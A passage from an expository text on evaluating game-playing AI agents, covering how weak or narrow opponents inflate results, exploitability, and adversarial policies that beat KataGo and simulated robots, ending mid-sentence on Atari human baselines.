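Zhang and colleagues varied the practice opponent. They started with a small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and had it play six simple games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and two bluffing games. The model's opponents ranged from a random player, through a copy of itself, to six strengths of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating possible continuations. The weakest version simulated at most five continuations and the strongest 1,000. The model won 57 percent of its games against the random player, but only 35 percent against the weakest tree search and 5 percent against the strongest.

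They trained a separate agent on the games from each pairing and tested every agent against the same four opponents: the random player, the strongest tree search, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Self-play produced the best agent. Games against very weak or very strong opponents provided fewer distinct actions to learn from, because the stronger side kept winning in the same way. Duplicating examples from games against the weakest tree search to match the number from self-play made the results worse.

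Miernik and Kowalski got better programs by training against a strong opponent, so self-play may not always be best. A model that loses 95 percent of its games has few good moves to learn from. Both studies suggest that repeatedly beating a weak, predictable opponent is a poor way to train.

The test results also show how misleading one opponent can be. Zhang and colleagues compared their own method, SCO-PAL, with the untrained model and two other training methods. These are the tic-tac-toe scores, with a draw counted as half a win:

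| Agent | Random player | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 64% | 55% | 45% | 6% |
| Trained to copy moves from won games | 78% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| SPAG, an earlier self-play method | 75% | 98% | 33% | 0% |
| SCO-PAL | 76% | 55% | 71% | 10% |

The second agent beat GPT-3.5 in every game and lost every game to the tree search. A competent tic-tac-toe player can always force a draw, so this agent was not competent. It also scored better against GPT-3.5 than against a player that moves at random, which is odd if GPT-3.5 is the stronger player. GPT-3.5 probably kept repeating the same replies, so one winning sequence of moves was enough to beat it every time, whereas a random player sometimes blocks a winning sequence by accident. The agent had not trained against GPT-3.5, so it probably found this sequence by luck.

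That one result also distorts the average. The copying agent averages 60.5 percent over the four opponents, the highest in the table. SCO-PAL averages 53 percent, even though it does better against both GPT-4 and the tree search.

### Holding out for gin

Weak opponents can also make a bad strategy look good by giving it time to work. In gin rummy, each player tries to arrange ten cards into runs and sets, and the leftover cards are called deadwood. A player can end the hand by "knocking" once their deadwood is worth ten points or less, or wait until it reaches zero, which is called gin and earns a bonus.

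Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, wrote a rule-based expert that knocks as soon as it can, then changed only its knocking rule so that it held out for gin. In 600 games against a random player, the altered version reached gin 96 percent of the time. Against their self-play champion, the strongest agent they had trained by then, the change cut the expert's win rate from 70 to 15 percent.

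These figures show that a random player hardly ever ends the game in time to punish an opponent who waits. The champion can knock while the other player is still collecting cards. Because the figures measure different things, they don't show a drop in a single score.

When Kelidari and colleagues rewarded learning agents mainly for gin in gin rummy, the agents went gin in 22 percent of games against the random player and won 98.3 percent overall. When they rewarded knocking, the agents knocked in 97 percent of games and won 99.4 percent. A developer who tested only against random play would see two styles that were almost equally successful. But against the expert, agents reached gin in less than 1 percent of games under every reward scheme, even when the reward for gin was three times the reward for a knock.

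### The case for a fixed script

Kelidari and colleagues used their scripted expert as the main opponent for grading every agent, and they give the best defence of scripted opponents here. They argue that an opponent used for grading should separate strong agents from weak ones, stay the same for every comparison and be fast enough to play thousands of games. Their expert can play 600 games in about two minutes, whereas a language-model opponent took 9 to 27 seconds to make a single move.

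The expert follows simple rules, starting by checking every valid arrangement of its hand to find the one with the least deadwood. It picks up the face-up card only if that would reduce its deadwood, discards whichever card leaves the least, and knocks at the first opportunity. It ignores what the opponent might hold, but it still beat every agent the researchers trained, winning between 70 and 99 percent of the time.

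The scripted expert was a useful opponent because it was harder to beat than the others. Their best agent won only 34 percent of its games against it and 51 percent against the old champion, and their agents typically beat the random player more than 99 percent of the time. A self-play opponent also changes whenever the developer retrains it, so researchers elsewhere can't easily repeat the comparison.

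SMAC's scripts still pose some challenge, because the enemy often has more or better units. Michalski and colleagues note that simply running forward and attacking leads to a quick defeat in most scenarios. Training against a script can also work reasonably well. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, one type of agent trained against a single scripted strategy did only about three percentage points worse than after self-play, and slightly better than agents trained against their own earlier versions. Shuffling the cards may have helped, since it prevents an agent from winning every game with the same sequence of moves.

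Testing every method against the same opponent doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because some methods adapt to that opponent's behavior more than others. In Kim and colleagues' test with ten training combinations, LAIES won 60 percent of its battles against familiar enemies and MAPPO won 54 percent. Against unfamiliar enemies, LAIES won 10 percent and MAPPO 20 percent. The margins are noisy, but a researcher who tested only on the familiar enemies would probably have picked the wrong method.

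The defence is much stronger if developers never train against the script. Kelidari and colleagues kept their expert out of training but used it to choose which saved version of each agent to keep. They acknowledge that this makes their headline results somewhat optimistic, since they report the best of several versions. The same kind of selection can happen across a research field, as people keep the methods that do well on a popular benchmark and drop the rest. Ellis and colleagues call this "community-wide overfitting" and recommend testing on several benchmarks.

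Kelidari and colleagues have also published their expert's code, so anyone can now train against it. In gin rummy, a player who knocks loses the hand if the opponent's deadwood is equal or lower. The expert knocks as soon as it can, regardless of what the opponent might hold, so an agent could probably learn to keep its own deadwood low and wait for the expert to knock. Its win rate would then rise, but it might play no better against other opponents.

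## Average results and the worst case

An agent's average result over a pool of opponents measures how well it does against that pool, so an agent with a high average could still do poorly against an opponent that someone chose or trained to beat it.

This would matter less if every game were transitive, meaning that we could rank the players so that each one beats everyone below it. An agent that beats a strong opponent in a transitive game will also beat all the weaker ones. In a non-transitive game, such as rock-paper-scissors, no such ranking exists because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

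### Nine rock bots and one scissors bot

An agent's best response is the strategy that does best against that particular agent. To work out how much damage it can do, let *u*(*A*, *B*) be agent *A*'s average score against opponent *B*, with a draw again counting as half a win. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, there is a score *v* that a player can guarantee with perfect play, whatever the opponent does. This is the value of the game, and in rock-paper-scissors it is ½. An agent's exploitability is the gap between the value and what the agent gets against its best response:

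exploitability of *A* = *v* − *u*(*A*, best response to *A*).

Suppose an evaluator tests three agents against a pool of nine bots that always play rock and one that always plays scissors.

| Agent | Average score against the pool | Score against its best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 90% | 0% | ½ |
| Always rock | 55% | 0% | ½ |
| Random, each move a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |

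Always-paper has by far the best average, but it loses every game to an opponent that always plays scissors, so its exploitability is as high as possible. The random player has the lowest average. Against any opponent, it wins, draws and loses a third of its games each on average, so it can't be exploited, but it also can't exploit anyone else, even a bot that has played rock nine hundred times in a row.

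Always-paper's average also depends on how many copies of each bot are in the pool. It scores 50 percent against one rock bot and one scissors bot, 80 percent against four rock bots and one scissors bot, and 99 percent against 99 rock bots and one scissors bot. The extra rock bots provide no new information about the agent. An evaluator could easily skew an average this way by accident, by filling a pool with bots that are quick to write or with many saved versions of one program.

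*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposed a remedy called Nash averaging. It is based on a game in which two managers each pick one player from the same league, and the two picks play each other. Neither manager knows the other's pick in advance, so each picks at random with certain probabilities. The managers are in a Nash equilibrium if neither could do better by changing only their own probabilities. Nash averaging rates each player by its average score against opponents picked with the equilibrium probabilities. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

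Suppose two managers each pick a bot from a league of nine rock bots, one scissors bot and one always-paper bot. A manager who usually picked rock bots would lose to one who picked always-paper. In equilibrium, each manager picks rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, so each rock bot is picked with probability 1/27. Always-paper scores 50 percent against this mix. Adding a tenth rock bot would not change that score, because it would only divide rock's third into smaller shares.

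This method deals with copies, but it does not measure exploitability. If the random player joins the league, it scores 50 percent, the same as always-paper. The method also cannot account for an opponent that nobody has entered. Without the scissors bot, both managers would pick always-paper every time, and always-paper would top the table. To find out how badly an agent can lose, someone has to search for the opponent that beats it.

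### Winning by falling over

Self-play should help with this, because an agent that plays copies of itself should learn to exploit its own mistakes. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested how exploitable real self-play agents are.

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had trained to control simulated robots in two-player contests. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner so that it could no longer learn, then used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for winning. The blocker could observe what the runner did, but the attackers had no access to the internals of the runner's network. Because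 a frozen opponent is effectively part of the environment, training an adversarial policy like this is an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

The normal blocker, which had trained alongside the runner, stopped it 47 percent of the time. The adversarial blocker stopped it 86 percent of the time, though it never stood up and lay on the ground in a contorted position. Gleave and colleagues trained the adversarial blocker for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of the 680 million to 1,360 million used to train the victims in their study.

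To find out why the adversary won, the researchers replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. Without the real view, the runner beat the adversary 99 percent of the time, but its losses to the normal blocker rose from 47 to 78 percent. So the adversary won by showing the runner something that upset its control of its own body, and hardly at all by getting in the way.

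Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of the time. An evaluator who tested the runner against a few odd but untrained opponents would have found nothing wrong with it.

The attack worked less well in other contests. In humanoid sumo, where a player that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of its attempts to tackle the adversary, but the adversary beat two others only 62 and 45 percent of the time, less often than normal opponents did. It did poorly against four-legged sumo robots. None of these robots was especially skilled, so a much better agent might have withstood the attack.

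### A bad Go player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores those suggestions. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

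The adversary began as a network that knew nothing about Go and trained by playing frozen copies of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. A beginner would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so the adversary first played an early version. Each time it was winning often enough, it moved on to a later version or one given more search.

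The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to prevent this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They repeated the attack on the patched version and got a second adversary with a completely different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

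The second adversary won all 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo playing without search, and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It won 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo would take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet even novices can beat the adversary at Go. Someone who rated Go players only by their results against KataGo would have to call this adversary the best player in the world. A strong baseline can therefore also inflate an agent's apparent ability when it is the only opponent.

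If the two sides take each colour equally often, Go is a symmetrical game and *v* is ½. KataGo scored 2.7 percent against this adversary, so its exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.50 − 0.03, or about 0.47. That is close to the maximum of 0.50, which is the exploitability of a rock-paper-scissors bot that always plays paper.

The trick also works for people. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that should let a professional beat anyone. Ordinary play gets very different results. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat a newer KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, and people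 in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains the blind spot in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players use rules of thumb to judge whether a surrounded group will survive, and some of these fail when the group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network seems to apply what it learned from ordinary groups and gets them wrong. People also find these shapes confusing at first but usually understand them after a short explanation.

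### Attempts to repair the damage

Gleave and colleagues tried to fix their victim robots by training them against the adversary that had beaten them. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports that the retrained victim resisted that adversary but lost to a newly trained one, and that it also got worse against normal opponents.

Something similar happened with KataGo on a larger scale. In December 2022, its developers began to start 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo, even at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions. It found a slightly different way to carry out the ring attack and won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

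Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued their attacks as the developers added positions, and they also built two defences of their own, described in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was nine rounds of training in which a version of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat that version. The second replaced the type of network that most Go programs use, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that the older design might be causing the blind spot.

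| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
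| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from taking a stone back. All the other attacks in the table are variants of the ring trick. People find the variants similar and equally easy to defend against, but a program that has learned to handle one may still lose to another.

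The defences did make attacks harder. The 65 percent win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27 percent when KataGo had 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI. The separately trained adversary that won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits won 4 percent at 4,096. But training that adversary took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train its victim, and training the last adversary in the nine-round series took 26 percent.

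Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders against them. But a defender has to find and fix every serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one. The researchers suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually remove this disadvantage.

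Another idea is to train an agent against many different opponents from the start, since a copy of the agent is likely to share its blind spots. Czempin and Gleave tested this with population-based training, in which one main agent trains against a group of opponents that are also learning. In Laser Tag, the first of the two small games they used, two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. Self-play agents trained for 25 million time steps, and an attacker needed fewer than 15 million on average to get ahead of them, although some agents were much harder to beat than others. Agents trained against populations of 20 to 80 opponents took longer to beat, and larger populations generally helped. However, the results were noisy, and training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as training one agent for the same number of steps.

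In the second game, Simple Push, adversaries never did better against the population-trained agents than normal self-play opponents did against self-play agents. Training against two opponents was enough to get this benefit. But Czempin and Gleave found no adversarial policy in the original game, and succeeded only after adding a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless messages. It is hard to know what these results imply for a game as complicated as Go.

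In the same interview, which Go Magic adapted from the All Things Go podcast, Wu said that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying research problem is still unsolved. Some combination of ring size and surrounding stones will probably still fool it. In August 2026 the project began using transformer networks for its self-play games, and KataGo's developers describe these as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. Nobody seems to have published an attack on them yet. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was smaller and trained differently, but its defeat is a good reason not to assume the new networks are safe.

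The project's Elo ratings wouldn't settle the question, because they come from games between KataGo networks. The developers caution that the ratings may be "mildly inflated due to only playing other KataGo nets". They sensibly mix many networks in these games to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but networks with a common ancestry may share a weakness that none of them exploits.

### Estimating the worst case in a large game

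In a small enough game, a computer can find the best response to an agent exactly by checking every possible line of play. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many to check, so researchers have to settle for the strongest opponent they can find.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2017) introduced local best response, a quick way to do this for poker programs. The method has access to the tested program's strategy, which it uses with the program's bets so far to calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. At each decision, it estimates how much each of a few possible actions would win if neither player bet again for the rest of the hand, then takes the best one. This is a crude way to play poker because it plans no future bets or bluffs, but it still won more from several leading programs than they would have lost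 by folding every hand.

This method depends on features of poker, so it can't be used directly in Go. A more general approach is to train an opponent by reinforcement learning, as Gleave and colleagues did. In *Approximate Exploitability* (first posted in 2020), Timbers, Bard and colleagues added a search that predicts the victim's replies using the victim's own network, much as the KataGo attack does. They tested it on a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Wang and colleagues report that the learned opponent won 90 percent of its Go games when the victim used no search and 65 percent when the victim used 800 visits. They estimate that the victim with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

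All these methods can show that an agent is exploitable, but none can show that it isn't. Suppose an evaluator finds some adversary *B*. The agent's true best response does at least as much damage as *B*, so

exploitability of *A* ≥ *v* − *u*(*A*, *B*).

This is a lower bound. Apart from chance error in the measured score, it holds however strange *B* is and however the evaluator found it. A failed search doesn't set an upper bound, because a winning adversary may still exist that this method did not find with this much effort.

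The old adversary, for example, won none of its 50 games against the repaired KataGo of May 2023. By the method used earlier for perfect records, its true win rate against KataGo at that setting was below about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But this bound applies only to the adversary as it was then. After more training, it won 47 percent of its games against the same network, even though KataGo was using far more search.

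Proving an upper bound takes an argument that covers every possible opponent, as Schaeffer and colleagues' solution of checkers does. For a game like Go, the best available substitute is to report how hard someone tried to beat the agent. "Using a fifth of the victim's training compute, we found no adversary that wins more than 10 percent of its games" is a useful claim if the attack method has beaten similar agents before, though a later method may do better.

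Reporting an adversary's training time also helps show that it did not win simply by being the stronger player. Anyone could beat KataGo by training a stronger Go program for longer, but that would not reveal a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked training time and checked that their adversary lost to weak players.

### Two card-game agents with similar records

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) measured both head-to-head results and exploitability in Legends of Code and Magic, the card game in which Miernik and Kowalski had evolved their programs. The game's reigning champion, ByteRL, which won the 2022 competition, chooses each move with a neural network and doesn't search ahead.

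Rubin built a search agent that draws up possible plans for its whole turn, samples many hands the opponent might hold, plays out one reply for each hand, and picks the plan with the best average result. In theory, this is a flawed way to play a game with hidden cards, because the agent plans as if it could see the opponent's hand in each sample. An opponent might be able to exploit that, so Rubin wanted to know whether the agent was exploitable as well as whether it could win.

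Rubin knew from early runs that the two agents were close, and that a win rate from 1,000 games could easily be off by three percentage points. Before the deciding head-to-head match, Rubin fixed the agent's settings, the number of games (10,000) and the random seeds that determined the deals, which ruled out stopping as soon as the score looked favourable or replaying the match with luckier cards. ByteRL drafted the cards, both players used identical decks, and they took turns going first. They played on the competition's official software with its limit of 200 milliseconds per move. Rubin's agent won 51.35 percent of the games (95 percent confidence interval 50.37 to 52.33 percent), a lead of about nine Elo points.

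Rubin then repeated a published attack on ByteRL, which trains an opponent specifically to beat it, and ran the same attack on two versions of the search agent that differed in how many possible sets of hidden cards they considered. The attackers' win rates varied from test to test, so the table gives both the average of the last five tests and the highest single result.

| Agent under attack | Attacker's average win rate at the end | Attacker's highest win rate |
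|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search agent, 16 imagined versions | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search agent, 64 imagined versions | 69.3% | 74.5% |

The gap between ByteRL and the 16-version agent is 28 percentage points. Rubin compares this with a head-to-head result in which a search agent won 50.5 percent of its games against ByteRL, which is practically a tie. Someone who saw only the match results would have thought the choice of agent made little difference.

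The average result and the attack results come from agents with different information. The agent that scored 50.5 percent sampled 64 versions of the hidden cards and had no information about the opponent's deck. The agents under attack had the exact list of cards in the attacker's deck, and Rubin found that this information also improved ordinary results, to 59.6 percent in one test. The agent that resisted the attack may therefore have been somewhat better than ByteRL, not just equal to it. Rubin never attacked the agent that played the 10,000 games, and ran only one attack on each of the others, so luck may explain why the 64-version agent did worse than the 16-version one.

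A slight difference in ordinary strength still can't explain a gap of 28 points. The most likely explanation is that ByteRL responds the same way to the same situation every time, so an attacker can learn its mistakes thoroughly, while search prevents some of these mistakes. That would fit the Go results, where adversaries usually won less often as KataGo searched more.

### Whether a weak adversary is a fair test

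Many Go players would object to calling KataGo exploitable on this evidence. It beats every human in ordinary play, and the adversary that beats it loses to novices. If strength means how well somebody plays Go, losing to an opponent that can hardly play shouldn't count for much. The attackers also had advantages that no tournament player gets, including unlimited practice against a frozen copy of KataGo. Someone with the same access to a human champion, whose memory was wiped after every game, would surely find a trick that worked. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, because nobody can play a game as complex as Go perfectly.

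Exploitability can also be a poor guide to ordinary results. In rock-paper-scissors, the random player is unexploitable but wins only a third of its games against a bot that always plays rock. A developer who cared only about the worst case might reject an agent that beats nearly everybody and choose one that has no edge over anyone. KataGo's record against professionals predicts how it will do against the next professional much better than its record against the adversary does.

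But an opponent motivated to win will look for exactly the kind of strategy that the adversary found, whether or not it would work against anyone else. A capable adversary can by definition adapt to the agent, so a claim about how an agent would do against one is about something close to the agent's worst case. An average over opponents who never tried to exploit the agent can't support that claim, however strong those opponents were.

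The frozen copy is also fairly realistic, because a program with fixed weights makes the same mistake until its developers retrain it, and anyone who can download or buy a copy can practise on it in private. A human champion who lost to the ring trick would work out what had gone wrong and avoid it the next day. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update the victim while an attacker is still learning, but the programs they tested did not do this.

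The history of KataGo supports this reply. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised against the program and analysed their games with it since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did, probably because most users wanted to learn from KataGo and few were trying to break it. Once the ring attack was public, other players used it to beat several top Go programs, including some the researchers had never trained against.

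## Strong opponents tested under weak conditions

The adversaries that beat KataGo were poor Go players. Conversely, an opponent with an excellent reputation can play badly because of the test conditions. A chess program wins its titles on good hardware, with current software and hours to compute its moves. Professional players win theirs in the full version of a game they have practised for years, usually with prize money at stake. An evaluator who changes these conditions may test the agent against an opponent much weaker than its reputation suggests.

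| Condition | How it can weaken the opponent |
|---|---|
| Time limits | It must move too soon, or can't save time on easy moves to spend on hard ones |
| Hardware | A program examines fewer positions, or lacks memory to store its results |
| Software version | The agent faces an old release instead of the current one |
| Missing aids | A program plays without its opening book, a stored collection of good first moves |
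| Restricted rules | People can't use many of the strategies they have practised |
| Unfamiliarity | People are new to the game, or have never met the agent and don't know its habits |
| Low stakes | People don't prepare, or they give up early |

Most of these conditions can weaken the agent too, so the important question is which side loses more.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. In chess, it was tested against Stockfish 8, an open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games, drew 72 and lost none.

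Both programs had one minute for each move. Stockfish ran 64 processor threads and had one gigabyte of hash memory, which stores positions it has already evaluated so that it doesn't have to evaluate them again. AlphaZero used four TPUs, Google's own chips for running neural networks. Silver and colleagues wrote that they chose these settings to match tournament conditions.

According to the chess site chess24, critics objected to the small memory, the unusual number of processor cores and the fixed minute per move, which kept Stockfish from playing obvious moves quickly and spending longer on difficult positions, as a good chess program does. Stockfish 8 was also the previous year's champion, so it was fair to ask how a newer version would have done. Some of the outcry may have rested on a wrong figure, since ChessBase, another chess site, later put the memory at 32 megabytes, a small fraction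 of the amount in the preprint. But the critics had a reasonable case that Stockfish might have won under fair conditions.

DeepMind ran a much longer match in early 2018, and the results appeared in *Science* that December. Each side now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish used its settings from the 2016 championship final. Google DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six.

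| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per player, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score, with draws as half a win | 64% | 57% |
| AlphaZero's lead by the Elo formula | 100 points | 52 points |

AlphaZero's lead roughly halved. If the games were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 68 to 134 Elo points for the first match and 44 to 60 for the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. But several conditions changed at once, so we can't tell from the two scores which complaint mattered most. More thinking time doesn't necessarily favour the opponent, since AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did in the 2017 tests.

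The unbeaten record in the first match was also less impressive than it looked, because a player that loses six games in 1,000 has about a 55 percent chance of playing 100 games without a loss.

DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against newer versions of Stockfish. VentureBeat reported that AlphaZero came out ahead against Stockfish 9, and also in games that began from common human openings or the championship's starting positions. An opening book helped Stockfish more. With one, it won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played black but still lost the match, according to the Chess.com article *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*.

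The critics were right that AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish was a poor test, but a better test did not reverse the result. AlphaZero was stronger than the Stockfish of its day, though by a smaller margin than the first match implied, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, still treats its victory as genuine. Samuel's program, by contrast, turned out to be much weaker than its win over Nealey suggested. A weak baseline therefore justifies running the test again but not assuming that the claim is false.

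The second match couldn't fully settle whether the hardware was evenly matched. Google DeepMind compared the speed of one of its chips with a commercial graphics card's, but cautioned that the designs are not directly comparable. Letting both programs examine the same number of positions would not be fair either, because AlphaZero examined about 80,000 per second and Stockfish about 70 million. An evaluator could instead match the two machines by price or by electricity use, but these methods might produce different margins.

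AlphaZero's name can also mislead people about its strength in a given test. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) included it in a tournament with Stockfish 16, a much later version than the one it played in 2017. Stockfish had 1.5 seconds per position and finished 465 rating points ahead, but AlphaZero was limited to 400 simulations per move, which took about 0.3 seconds. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero had time to examine nearly five million positions per move. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that Stockfish had completely overtaken AlphaZero, though someone who read only the names and ratings could conclude that it had. Ruoss and colleagues warn against direct comparisons between the programs.

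### A chess model that people find harder to beat than bots do

Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a neural network could play good chess without looking ahead. They took ten million human games from Lichess, a free chess website, and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The model plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

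Their largest model reached a rating of 2895, which they describe as grandmaster level, in 174 blitz games against people on Lichess. Blitz gives each player only a few minutes for the whole game. When the same model played mostly against bots, its rating after 228 games was only 2299. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2895 would score about 97 percent against one rated 2299.

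The choice of opponents even affects whether the model looks better than its teacher, Stockfish. With the settings that produced the training data, Stockfish was rated 2713 against bots. The model's rating against people was 182 points higher than that, but its rating against bots was 414 points lower. In the tournament, where each pair of programs played 400 games, the model was 412 points behind Stockfish, so the rating against bots is the better guide to this comparison.

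One of three explanations Ruoss and colleagues suggest for the gap is that bots, unlike people, don't resign hopeless positions. The model sometimes struggles to finish a won game. It rates several winning moves as equally good and has no memory of its earlier plan, so it can switch between plans until it draws or even loses. The researchers reduced this problem by letting Stockfish choose among the model's top five moves when both programs rated all five as almost certain wins, but bots still give the model more chances to go wrong.

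Another explanation is that the ratings of humans and bots are not on the same scale. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so few games connect the two groups, and the same rating can mean a different strength in each. In that case, some of the 596-point gap does not reflect how well anyone played.

The remaining explanation is that the model makes tactical mistakes that people often miss but bots punish. Chess masters who reviewed its games for Ruoss and colleagues found an aggressive style with many sacrifices. In one win against a person, the model made a piece sacrifice that was unsound by Stockfish's evaluation, but the opponent failed to take advantage and blundered six moves later. In most of its losses to bots, a single tactical blunder lost the game.

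These explanations are compatible, and Ruoss and colleagues did not measure how much each contributes. The masters' comments are good evidence that unpunished mistakes account for some of the gap. Blitz probably lets more mistakes go unpunished, because people have little time to check whether a sacrifice works, while the model needs less than a tenth of a second per move. A grandmaster in a slow game might refute many more sacrifices.

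Ruoss and colleagues limit their claim of grandmaster-level play to human opponents. They also acknowledge that an opponent who played the model many times might find weaknesses, since it nearly always makes the same move in the same position.

### Human scores in Atari games

Human baselines can be weak simply because the people haven't had much practice. The best-known case comes from old Atari video games, a popular test for reinforcement learning. Researchers usually report an agent's score in each game as

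normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random),

where "random" is the score of a player that presses buttons at random. An agent that matches the human baseline gets 100 percent.

The usual baseline comes from a 2015 *Nature* paper by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind. Their human player was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. That is enough to understand most of these games, but dedicated players have spent years on some of them.

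Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, compared agents with human world records instead of the usual baseline, which they call a "beginner". They found records for 58 games. On the usual scale, the median record was about 4,400 percent, so in a typical game the record holder's lead over random play was about 44 times the tester's.

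The published scores of Rainbow, one of the best agents of the time, had a median of about 200 percent on the usual scale, so in half of the games its lead over random play was at least twice the tester's. Measured against the records, the same scores had a median of 4.2 percent, and Rainbow was superhuman in only two of the 58 games.

Time limits also reduced the number of human records that agents beat. Researchers often stopped each agent's game after five or 30 minutes, whereas many human records took hours. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter conditions, it beat no records in five-minute games, one in 30-minute games and three with no effective time limit. Their improved version, Rainbow-IQN, beat four with no effective limit.

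Researchers continued to use the easier baseline. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes how DeepMind claimed superhuman performance for its agent Agent57 after it beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. The review argues that agents were still far from superhuman, partly because they needed much more practice than people, and recommends counting how many human world records an agent breaks.

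By that standard, agents have improved a great deal since 2019. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) compares several agents with the records. In the first ten games alphabetically, Agent57 beats three records (Alien, Assault and Battle Zone), and the study's own agent beats the same three with one-hundredth as much training. Rainbow-IQN had beaten only four records in all 58 games. But the newer agents still fall far short in some games. In Amidar, Agent57 scored about 30,000, compared with a record of about 104,000.

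*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists scores for an agent called Dreamer beside both kinds of human baseline. The last two columns here apply the formula above to four of the games:

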